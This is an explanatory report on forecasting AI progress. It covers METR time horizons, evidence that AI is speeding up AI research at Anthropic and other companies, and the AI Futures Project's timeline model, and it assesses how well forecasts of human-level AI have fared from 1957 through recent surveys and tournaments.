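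An error that affects every model equally changes the horizons but not the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by allowing for uncertainty in the times people took on the tasks, including attempts in which they failed. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. However, METR may have used stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and distort the trend. Outsiders don't have the data to check this.

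The rate is therefore the more reliable half of the calculation as a description of the past, though it may still change. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the easier range can overstate the later pace of progress.

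Small changes in the doubling time also move the forecast date. If each doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before, starting at four months, the 23 months in the earlier example shrink to 18. If each takes a tenth longer, they grow to 29. In the first case, the doubling times (4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on) add up to less than 40 months however many there are, so the horizon would pass any finite length within 40 months. That may be less absurd than it sounds, because a system with all the skills for a one-year project might manage a ten-year project too. Two forecasters with the same data can disagree by years just because they assume different curve shapes.

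### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The main reason to expect a faster rate is that if AI helps researchers to improve AI, the next model will help them more, and progress may accelerate until AI does the research alone. An objection is that the work AI does best is only part of the job. Suppose a researcher spends half her week writing code and half choosing experiments and waiting for results. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, she finishes a week's work in 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 weeks, so she is 1.8 times as fast overall. Even instant coding would only double her speed. Thomas Kwa of METR has similarly argued that a large rise in Anthropic's code output doesn't imply an equal rise in research, though some of his colleagues disagree. Experiments also need computing power, which faster coding doesn't increase.

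The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks working at Anthropic, reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain this, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

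The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Most of the benchmarks test tasks with clear answers, where AI is already strongest. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR's time horizons suggest a smaller speed-up. If the whole field had doubled its pace, the doubling time should have fallen from a little over four months to about two, but the latest figure is 3.6 months. The comparison is rough because a trend fitted over several years responds slowly to recent models, and because Anthropic may be moving faster than its rivals.

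OpenAI's figures show wider use of AI more clearly than faster progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that in September 2026 the company's research staff used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of their own. This measures the amount of agent work, some of which may have been useless. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) is more informative because it gives success rates. In October the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users.

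In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its newest model was above the trend, and the company attributed this to more computing power and investment. The following month, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. He may have been speaking more loosely than the company did in its report, or the company's position may have changed.

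The companies could all be right, since they use AI differently and measure progress on different indexes. None of them has run the decisive experiment of having comparable teams do the same research with and without AI. The evidence so far supports the claim that work with clear answers has sped up at Anthropic, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the industry has sped up by a similar amount.

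Forecasters had thought a larger acceleration unlikely. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters about effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, so software that needs half the computing power counts as a doubling. They asked how likely it was that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018. The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18% when they had to assume that AI outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research projects. METR's estimate for Anthropic is still below a threefold acceleration, and such a small survey is weak evidence of what experts in general believed.

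### The AI Futures Project's model

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have done the most to turn the feedback argument into dates. Their *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can come well before the median if the remaining probability is spread over several decades.

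The group's current model has three main milestones. The first is an automated coder, an AI that a leading company would keep rather than all its human programmers. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which would replace the human researchers too. The third, an AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work, is the closest to AGI, although it is stricter than the Forecasting Research Institute's definition.

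The model simulates growth in effective compute, from more hardware and better software, and estimates how much of the work AI can do at each level. As AI does more, software improves faster, which raises effective compute further. The group originally used METR's time horizons to estimate the level of effective compute an automated coder requires. In August 2026 they added two alternatives: the leading AI company's revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, which they call uplift.

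The date given by their simple version of the uplift method depends heavily on the estimate of current uplift. If AI makes programmers twice as fast, uplift is 2 and the extra speed is 1. Kokotajlo's central guesses were that this extra speed doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, or an extra speed of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. The table repeats the calculation from the same start date with other estimates of uplift from the group's post.

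| Present uplift | Where the estimate comes from | Doublings needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study, which METR thought too low | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | 6.6 | Spring 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | 2.7 | Autumn 2027 |

The group found it somewhat encouraging that forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people guessed the key numbers for all three methods. They tried not to look at the results while choosing those numbers, but acknowledge that they may have favoured numbers that fit their existing views.

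In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave final dates for the automated coder that also include their personal judgment about what the model leaves out.

| Forecaster | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

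Three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the minds of Lifland and colleagues. They calculated that it implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which is roughly the result of attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a multiplying scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Even in the most aggressive of their August forecasts, such a speed-up by November had less than a 4% chance. The assessment was the main reason they now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

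Lifland's change is the most striking. In August he saw a 50% chance that an automated coder would arrive after January 2030, but by November he expected a more advanced system in 2027. The new dates also vary by method. Extrapolating the recent improvement in "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments) gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating the speed-up that staff report in their own work gives mid-2028. The full model, restricted to simulations that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

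METR's result is a reason to expect earlier dates, but it also counts against the model, because the result was very improbable under it. The forecasters looked for the mistake and reached no firm conclusion. Their forecasts, like those from 2009, are conditional, and assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

Kokotajlo's dates became later after *AI 2027* appeared but have since moved earlier again. Press reports early in 2026 said he had moved AGI to 2034, but that forecast was for superintelligence, a later milestone, and is now out of date. It came from a version of the model from around the turn of the year. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that his own median for an automated coder was late 2029 at that time, then mid-2028 in April and November 2027 in August.

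### The sceptics

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about the method and set no date, so a researcher could have agreed with the 76% whether they expected a new technique to produce AGI in 2029 or didn't expect AGI until 2100. The term "current approaches" is also ambiguous. Today's agents rely on much more training in reasoning and on better memory than those of early 2025, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is scaling or something new.

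In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said AGI was about a decade away. Asked what the bottlenecks were, he replied, "Actually making it work." FutureSearch (2025), which contributed to the timeline forecast for *AI 2027*, thought superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other contributors expected. Both doubted how quickly AI could go from impressive demonstrations to dependable work, which benchmarks measure poorly.

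Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes this case with recent data, comparing the 80% horizons in OpenAI's and Google's internal work with those extrapolated from benchmark scores. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were 111 and 114 times longer.

His gap is far bigger than the factor of two or three that Redwood Research estimated for companies' internal tasks. This is probably partly because he used 80% reliability and his benchmark horizons are extrapolations. At 50% reliability, OpenAI's figures suggest a horizon of around three hours on its research tasks. METR's latest figure, a working week, is about 13 times longer, if it is also for 50%. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. But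 even on the smaller estimates, a time horizon isn't the length of job an employer can safely delegate.

Whether this refutes early dates depends on how the gap changes. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would delay the forecast dates by about 20 months at four months per doubling. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If he is right, the delay will keep getting longer, and the benchmark trend will be a poor guide to when AI can do most paid work. Four months of data from one company is too little to tell whether he is right.

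Several well-known observers have moved the other way. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks those who revised their dates should have done so months earlier, because METR mostly confirmed what the companies had been saying. Many of these people were responding to the same assessment of one company, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the assessment itself.

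## How did forecasts of human-level AI made before 2015 fare?

The best-known early forecasts of human-level AI were wrong by decades, but much of the field never agreed with them. The surveys taken between 1972 and 2011 gave median dates at least 23 years away. A widely cited finding that experts predict AI no better than laypeople was based on a misread spreadsheet.

### Simon, Newell and Minsky

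Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made four ten-year predictions in a speech Simon gave in 1957. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints them. The table also includes two later forecasts, which Muehlhauser (2016) traced to their original sources for the funder Open Philanthropy.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Did it come true? |
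|---|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | In 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important theorem | 1957 | 1967 | By 2026, on a generous reading |
| Critics will find considerable aesthetic value in a computer's music | 1957 | 1967 | No clear date |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs or statements about them | 1957 | 1967 | No |
| Machines will be able to do any work a man can do (Simon) | 1960 | 1980 | Not yet |
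| The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" within a generation (Marvin Minsky) | 1967 | About 1997 | Not by then |

IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, so that prediction took 40 years instead of ten.

The date for the theorem depends on what "discover" means. In the early 2000s, Colton concluded in *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics* that computers had found important conjectures and proved well-known results, but had not both discovered and proved any theorem that mathematicians considered important. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million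 lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day.

This doesn't meet Colton's standard, because Riemann supplied the statement. Alpöge also guided the search, though he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). If finding the proof is enough and a computer may share the credit, the prediction had come true by 2026, 69 years after it was made.

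The other two predictions, about music and psychology, are vaguer. Simon mentioned in the same speech that a competent judge already found one computer's compositions aesthetically interesting, so it is unclear what more a computer had to do to fulfill the music prediction. ACT-R is the kind of psychological theory that he and Newell had in mind, but most psychologists still don't write their theories as programs.

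Simon's forecast about "any work that a man can do" is often dated to 1965, as in *A Minimal Architecture for General Cognition* (Gashler, Kindle and Smith, 2015), but Muehlhauser found it in a text from 1960. He doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expects people to keep their comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with others face to face.

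But comparative advantage concerns relative costs. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him. Simon could have believed both that machines would be able to do every job and that employers would still hire people for some. Such machines would cost too much to count as HLMI, but his claim about what they could do was still wrong in 1980.

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as making an even bolder forecast, that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. The quote deserves no weight, because Minsky denied saying it and Muehlhauser gives several reasons to distrust the article. For example, it called Alan Turing "Ronald" and said a robot could explore the moon alone for months when the robot could barely navigate a straight corridor.

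### What did other researchers expect?

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, took part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field, but he didn't share Simon's optimism. Muehlhauser quotes him writing in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, was also skeptical. He asked "how long do we have to wait?" when Minsky offered bets in 1961 on what an existing IBM computer might do with the right program.

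Shannon also made a good guess about the method. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new kind of computer, in which each function was spread over many components and no single component had a simple job. This is a fair description of a trained neural network. He gave no date for it, and in 1963 he expected little from simulated networks of nerve cells in the next decade or two.

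The earliest known survey dates from 1972. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reports that 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence were asked how long it would take to build a computing system with "intelligence at adult human level". According to Muehlhauser, 27% answered 20 years or less, 32% 20 to 50 years and 42% more than 50 years.

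Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, reads the middle answer differently. The survey seems to have offered only a few options, including 50 years, so people who expected AI in 35 years may have rounded up. On this reading, about three quarters chose 50 years or more. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, also say that a majority did. On Muehlhauser's reading, only 42% expected human-level AI to take longer than 50 years. On either reading, only about a quarter expected it within 20 years.

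Grace pointed out in 2015 that almost three quarters of the 1972 answers had not yet been proved wrong. The 50-year answer failed when 2022 passed without human-level AI, but it was a much better forecast than Simon's. If human-level AI arrives in 2035, the 50-year answer will have been 13 years out.

The poll can't show what the field believed when Simon gave his speech, because by 1972 the respondents had seen 15 years of slow progress. Michie also says almost nothing about how they were chosen. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications didn't discuss the pace of progress towards human-level AI, so the sceptics may have had less reason to write about it.

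In his own article, Michie made an early version of the case for cognitive architectures. He listed seven abilities that an "Integrated Cognitive System" would need, such as making plans, recovering from errors and learning from past failures, and reported that each already existed in some experimental program. He thought complete but primitive working models were not far off. Goertzel was in a similar position in 2009, with many of the parts built but no complete system. But Michie set aside the question of how long it would take to get from a primitive model to near-human performance, and said forecasters had no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress. The ability he considered most important, drawing general rules from examples, was also the one researchers understood least.

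By 2006 at least one group was far more pessimistic. In the poll mentioned earlier, 41% said that computers would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The poll took place that July at AI@50, a conference hosted by Dartmouth College. *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Moor, 2006) describes the event as partly a celebration of the original workshop.

It is unclear who the respondents were. Goertzel and colleagues call them a handpicked group of academic AI researchers, but AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports that the number of respondents is unknown and repeats Muehlhauser's suggestion that many were probably college students. Some may also have taken "every aspect" to include consciousness. A person who thinks machines can't be conscious could answer "never" and still expect machines to do every job.

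AI Impacts lists the surveys from this period with their median dates.

| Year | Survey | Respondents | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Michie | 67 | 2022 | 50 |
| 2005 | Bainbridge | 26 | 2085 | 80 |
| 2006 | AI@50 | Unknown | After 2056 | More than 50 |
| 2007 | Klein (online) | 888 | 2030–2050 | 23–43 |
| 2009 | AGI-09 conference | 21 | 2040 | 31 |
| 2011 | Winter Intelligence conference | 35 | 2050 | 39 |

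These surveys asked different questions of very different groups, so the table doesn't show a trend. But it is evidence against the joke that AI researchers have always said human-level AI is twenty years away.

### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of these forecasts. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation, searched the literature since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 said when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the year by which the chance reached 50% if the forecaster gave probabilities. If someone predicted only a partial or a superhuman AI, he used that date unchanged.

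The predictions varied widely, and gaps of 50 years were common. But 34 of the 95 were for dates 16 to 25 years after they were made. I. J. Good, a mathematician and wartime codebreaker, repeatedly predicted advances about that far ahead. According to Muehlhauser, Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he expected machines to set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978, 16 years away, and in 1970 he predicted a machine far beyond human intelligence for about 1994, 24 years away.

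About a third of the predictions placed human-level AI roughly 20 years ahead. Researchers may have favored such a date because it makes their work seem important but is too distant to embarrass anyone soon, though the data don't establish the cause.

Armstrong and Sotala tested another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, when it might still save them. They rejected it because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

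In their most quoted result, Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 predictions by "experts" with 33 by "non-experts". Of the expert predictions, 34% put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 39% of the non-expert ones. The two distributions looked almost identical, and the researchers concluded that experts seemed to add nothing.

### The misread column

In 2016 Katja Grace reported on the AI Impacts blog that this comparison was a mistake. The public dataset recorded how each person had reached their prediction, but not who was an expert. There were eight possible entries for the method, such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". The last apparently covered both experts who relied on their own intuition and laypeople who relied on experts. Exactly 62 predictions had this entry, the same as the supposed number of experts. Armstrong and Sotala both agreed that there had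 been an error.

The "non-experts" therefore included Ben Goertzel and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, while the "experts" included Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article. Ray Kurzweil, Good and three others appeared in both groups because they gave reasons for their dates on some occasions but not others.

Grace's team didn't have time to classify everyone properly, but it had already sorted an edited version of the data by occupation. Armstrong used these groups for a new analysis.

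| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups do differ, and AGI researchers were the most optimistic. But Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and a few more predictions could change these percentages considerably. The table also shows only what people predicted. Many more of the predicted dates would have to pass before we could tell whether AI researchers are more accurate than others.

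The wide disagreement, the cluster and the result about life expectancy still hold because they don't depend on the misread column. Another finding also holds, but it is weak. Armstrong and Sotala saw the same pattern in 15 predictions that had already failed, and suspected that recent forecasters were repeating old errors. But by 2012 only predictions whose dates had passed could have failed, which excluded almost every long-range forecast. The failed predictions were therefore bound to be mostly short or medium-range, whatever the quality of the reasoning behind them.

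### How widespread was the optimism?

Muehlhauser read several histories of AI and concluded that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. For decades afterward, few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility. He thinks another boom in the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to one narrow job. The collection he studied, an edited version of Armstrong and Sotala's, contains only three predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. Researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of the boom, to warn one another about inflated expectations.

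He also warns against drawing strong conclusions from the collection. Of its 65 forecasts, 46 come from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and a series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who searched for forecasts had ties to the futurists, and people with other contacts might have found quite different forecasts.

Muehlhauser guesses that if he had studied the early claims at the time for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to people like Simon and Minsky, he might well have believed them. After more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have agreed with Shannon and Pierce, especially if he had read the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique of AI, which he considers largely correct. He admits that he can't be sure, because he already knew how the forecasts had turned out. His guess is still relevant to any developer's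 forecast because it suggests that the arguments against the early dates were available at the time to people who looked for them.

### Dates based on computing power

All three forecasts from 1971 to 1992 extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match the brain's. The roboticist Hans Moravec made two of them. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated that a humanlike computer would need about ten trillion calculations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

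The hardware arrived on time or early, since a graphics card of about that speed cost less than $1,000 by 2017. Human-level AI did not follow, so either Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was too low or the software was missing. There are still a few years left for his forecast of a $1,000 computer that thinks like a person to come true. Peter Voss's plan for a human-level system on a single off-the-shelf machine depends on this being possible.

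Armstrong and Sotala quote Kurzweil's main forecast, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Language models have already passed the common five-minute version, so by that standard the forecast came true four years early. A stricter version would leave it open until the end of 2029. His forecast of human-level AI by the same year also remains open.

Armstrong and Sotala object that "Moore's law hence AI" arguments work only if AI needs no new ideas, and that forecasters often don't show that this is so. They distinguish steady work, which managers can schedule fairly well, from insight, which nobody can schedule. Goertzel's ten-year plan also depended on the claim that only steady work remained. Still, a forecast based on hardware has the advantage that others can check each part of it. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and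 Ó hÉigeartaigh later concluded that models are generally better than expert judgement. Moravec's forecast shows how a model helps even when its conclusion is wrong, because readers can see that the hardware trend held but the link from hardware to intelligence did not.

### Does past failure show that today's forecasts are wrong?

People often dismiss early dates for human-level AI on the grounds that such forecasts have always been wrong, and the record does justify some distrust. Simon, Newell and Minsky knew as much about AI as anyone alive, but they badly underestimated the difficulty. Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts judge best when they get quick feedback on repeated tasks, and forecasters of human-level AI get almost none. A forecaster's seniority or confidence therefore makes a date little more credible, and the range around it should be wide.

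But this argument is weaker than it seems. Until human-level AI first arrives, every forecast of it whose date has passed will have failed. In 1996 the same was true of forecasts of a computer chess champion, and in early November 2026 it was true of forecasts of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Armstrong and Sotala had used the hypothesis, 14 years before it was proved, as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date, and had suggested that it was unlikely to be solved soon because it had been open for so long.

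An old formula, Laplace's rule of succession, turns this kind of reasoning into a number. If something has failed to happen in each of the past *n* years, the chance that it will happen in the next *m* years is

m / (n + m + 1)

In 2012 the Riemann hypothesis had been open for 153 years, so the rule gave a 14/168, or 8%, chance of a proof within 14 years. In 2009, counting from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, it gave a 10/64, or 16%, chance of human-level AI within ten years. Goertzel put the chance at 80%. He needed very strong evidence to justify such a gap, and an untested design didn't provide it.

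In 2026 the same rule gives 10/81, or 12%. This is a lower probability of human-level AI within ten years than it gave in 2009, although computers have since learned to hold conversations, write software and prove famous conjectures. The rule is a reasonable starting point but a poor final estimate, because it counts only the years of failure.

A forecast can also be late without being entirely wrong. Simon and Newell's chess prediction took four times as long to come true as they expected, and their theorem prediction took about seven times as long. If Goertzel's ten-year forecast were late by the same factors, human-level AI would arrive between 2049 and 2078. But two predictions from one speech are far too few to establish a typical delay, especially since they are the two that clearly or arguably came true.

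The early failures were also connected. According to a history of the period that Muehlhauser cites, the first AI researchers believed that a program that mastered chess would reveal the core of human intelligence. Chess programs turned out to be good only at chess, so everyone whose date relied on that belief was wrong for the same reason. Today's forecasters may share a different mistake, such as assuming that skill at tasks with checkable answers will carry over to the rest of human work. The record from the 1960s is a good reason to look for such a mistake, but only evidence about current systems can show whether today's forecasters are making one.

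## How have forecasts of AI progress made since 2015 fared?

Since 2015, forecasters have mostly expected AI to take longer than it did to do well on benchmarks and in mathematics. Company leaders and people who expected capable robots or driverless cars more often gave dates that were too early. Most forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on GDP or employment by now. Nearly all these forecasts concern events much narrower than human-level AI, so it is less clear what they imply about when human-level AI will arrive.

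### The milestones in the researcher surveys

In 2016, Katja Grace's team asked AI researchers when AI would be able to do each of a list of tasks, and in 2022 it asked a mostly new group the same questions. In 2023, Alexander graded both sets of answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The table gives the year by which researchers thought AI had a 50% chance of being able to do each task. The entry for theorems takes account of AI's later results in mathematics.

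| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Prove a new theorem fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |
| Beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
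| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the best humans in a 5-kilometre race | 2026 | 2032 | Not by 2023 |

The 2016 group's forecasts looked very accurate at first. By Alexander's count, six milestones came before the group's median forecast dates and six came after. Only the Angry Birds milestone missed the date by which the researchers were 90% sure it would be reached.

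The 2022 group did much worse. It expected AI to master poker in 2027, although the program Pluribus had already beaten top professionals in 2019. ChatGPT came out about four months after the survey closed and met five milestones that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

Alexander found nine milestones that arrived earlier than the 2022 group expected and none that arrived later. None could yet have been late, because the group's earliest median date was 2024 and he was writing in 2023. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. If the group had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones should have arrived that far ahead of expectations.

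He suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of a date. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later. That is halfway between no change, as expected from people with settled views, and the six-year shift expected from people who always give the same number of years. If he is right, the 2016 group was partly lucky, because milestones that sounded five to ten years away happened to be about that far off.

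Grading the forecasts requires judgment. Alexander counted two milestones, transcribing speech and showing a filmed scene from a new angle, as achieved when scoring the 2016 group but not when scoring the 2022 group.

The software tasks in the table mostly arrived on time or early, while folding laundry was late. This is weak evidence of a general difference between software and physical tasks, because the other physical tasks, the race and assembling Lego, were not due until 2026. Some software tasks, including Angry Birds, were also late. But Grace and colleagues define a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year "if they chose to", and laboratories have little reason to spend a year on Angry Birds. A robot that folded clothes well would have plenty of buyers, so its absence is stronger evidence that the task was harder than researchers thought.

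### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI forecasts from Metaculus, with prize money for accuracy. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers, and Prieto (2023) scored the forecasts on them in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. Each forecast was a spread of probabilities over possible values, so he could check where in the spread the true value fell. If forecasters are unbiased, the true value should fall in the upper half as often as in the lower half.

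He found no overall bias across the 69 questions, but only because opposite errors cancelled out. The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, though this could be due to chance.

The benchmark result is the most relevant of these. Prieto points out that the computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and that the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines.

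The forecasts were not very accurate either. A forecaster who spread probability evenly over the whole range would have scored zero on Prieto's measure. The tournament's average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for similar questions across the site, and about 30% of the forecasts scored below zero. Alexander reports a similar pattern for yes-or-no questions. Metaculus beat Laplace's rule of succession on 56 AI questions, but by a smaller margin than on all 1,373 questions.

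Forecasters are also overconfident. In *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, Carlini (2025) describes asking his readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. One question was what share of the contestants in a programming competition the best AI would beat. Readers could have guaranteed a correct range by answering "0 to 100%", but their ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no answer could have fallen within more than half of them.

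### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other global risks. They argued in teams for four months and last revised their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT appeared. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what then happened.

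| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were surprised, but they had given the actual results about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters. The median expert had expected the Olympiad gold in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

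The forecasters' pessimism about AI did not extend to every technology. In the same tournament, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and climate experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

Across all 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the typical member of either group did not beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. Still, a forecaster who expects a trend in AI to change needs a specific reason.

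Forecasters also underestimated progress in a contest that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that actual scores on MATH and other benchmarks were at the far upper end of what forecasters had thought possible. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had adjusted, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

### Forecasts one year ahead

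A less distinguished group forecast well over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey in which 421 people, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter, predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most of those who worked in AI had five years' experience or less, and half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030.

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
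|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
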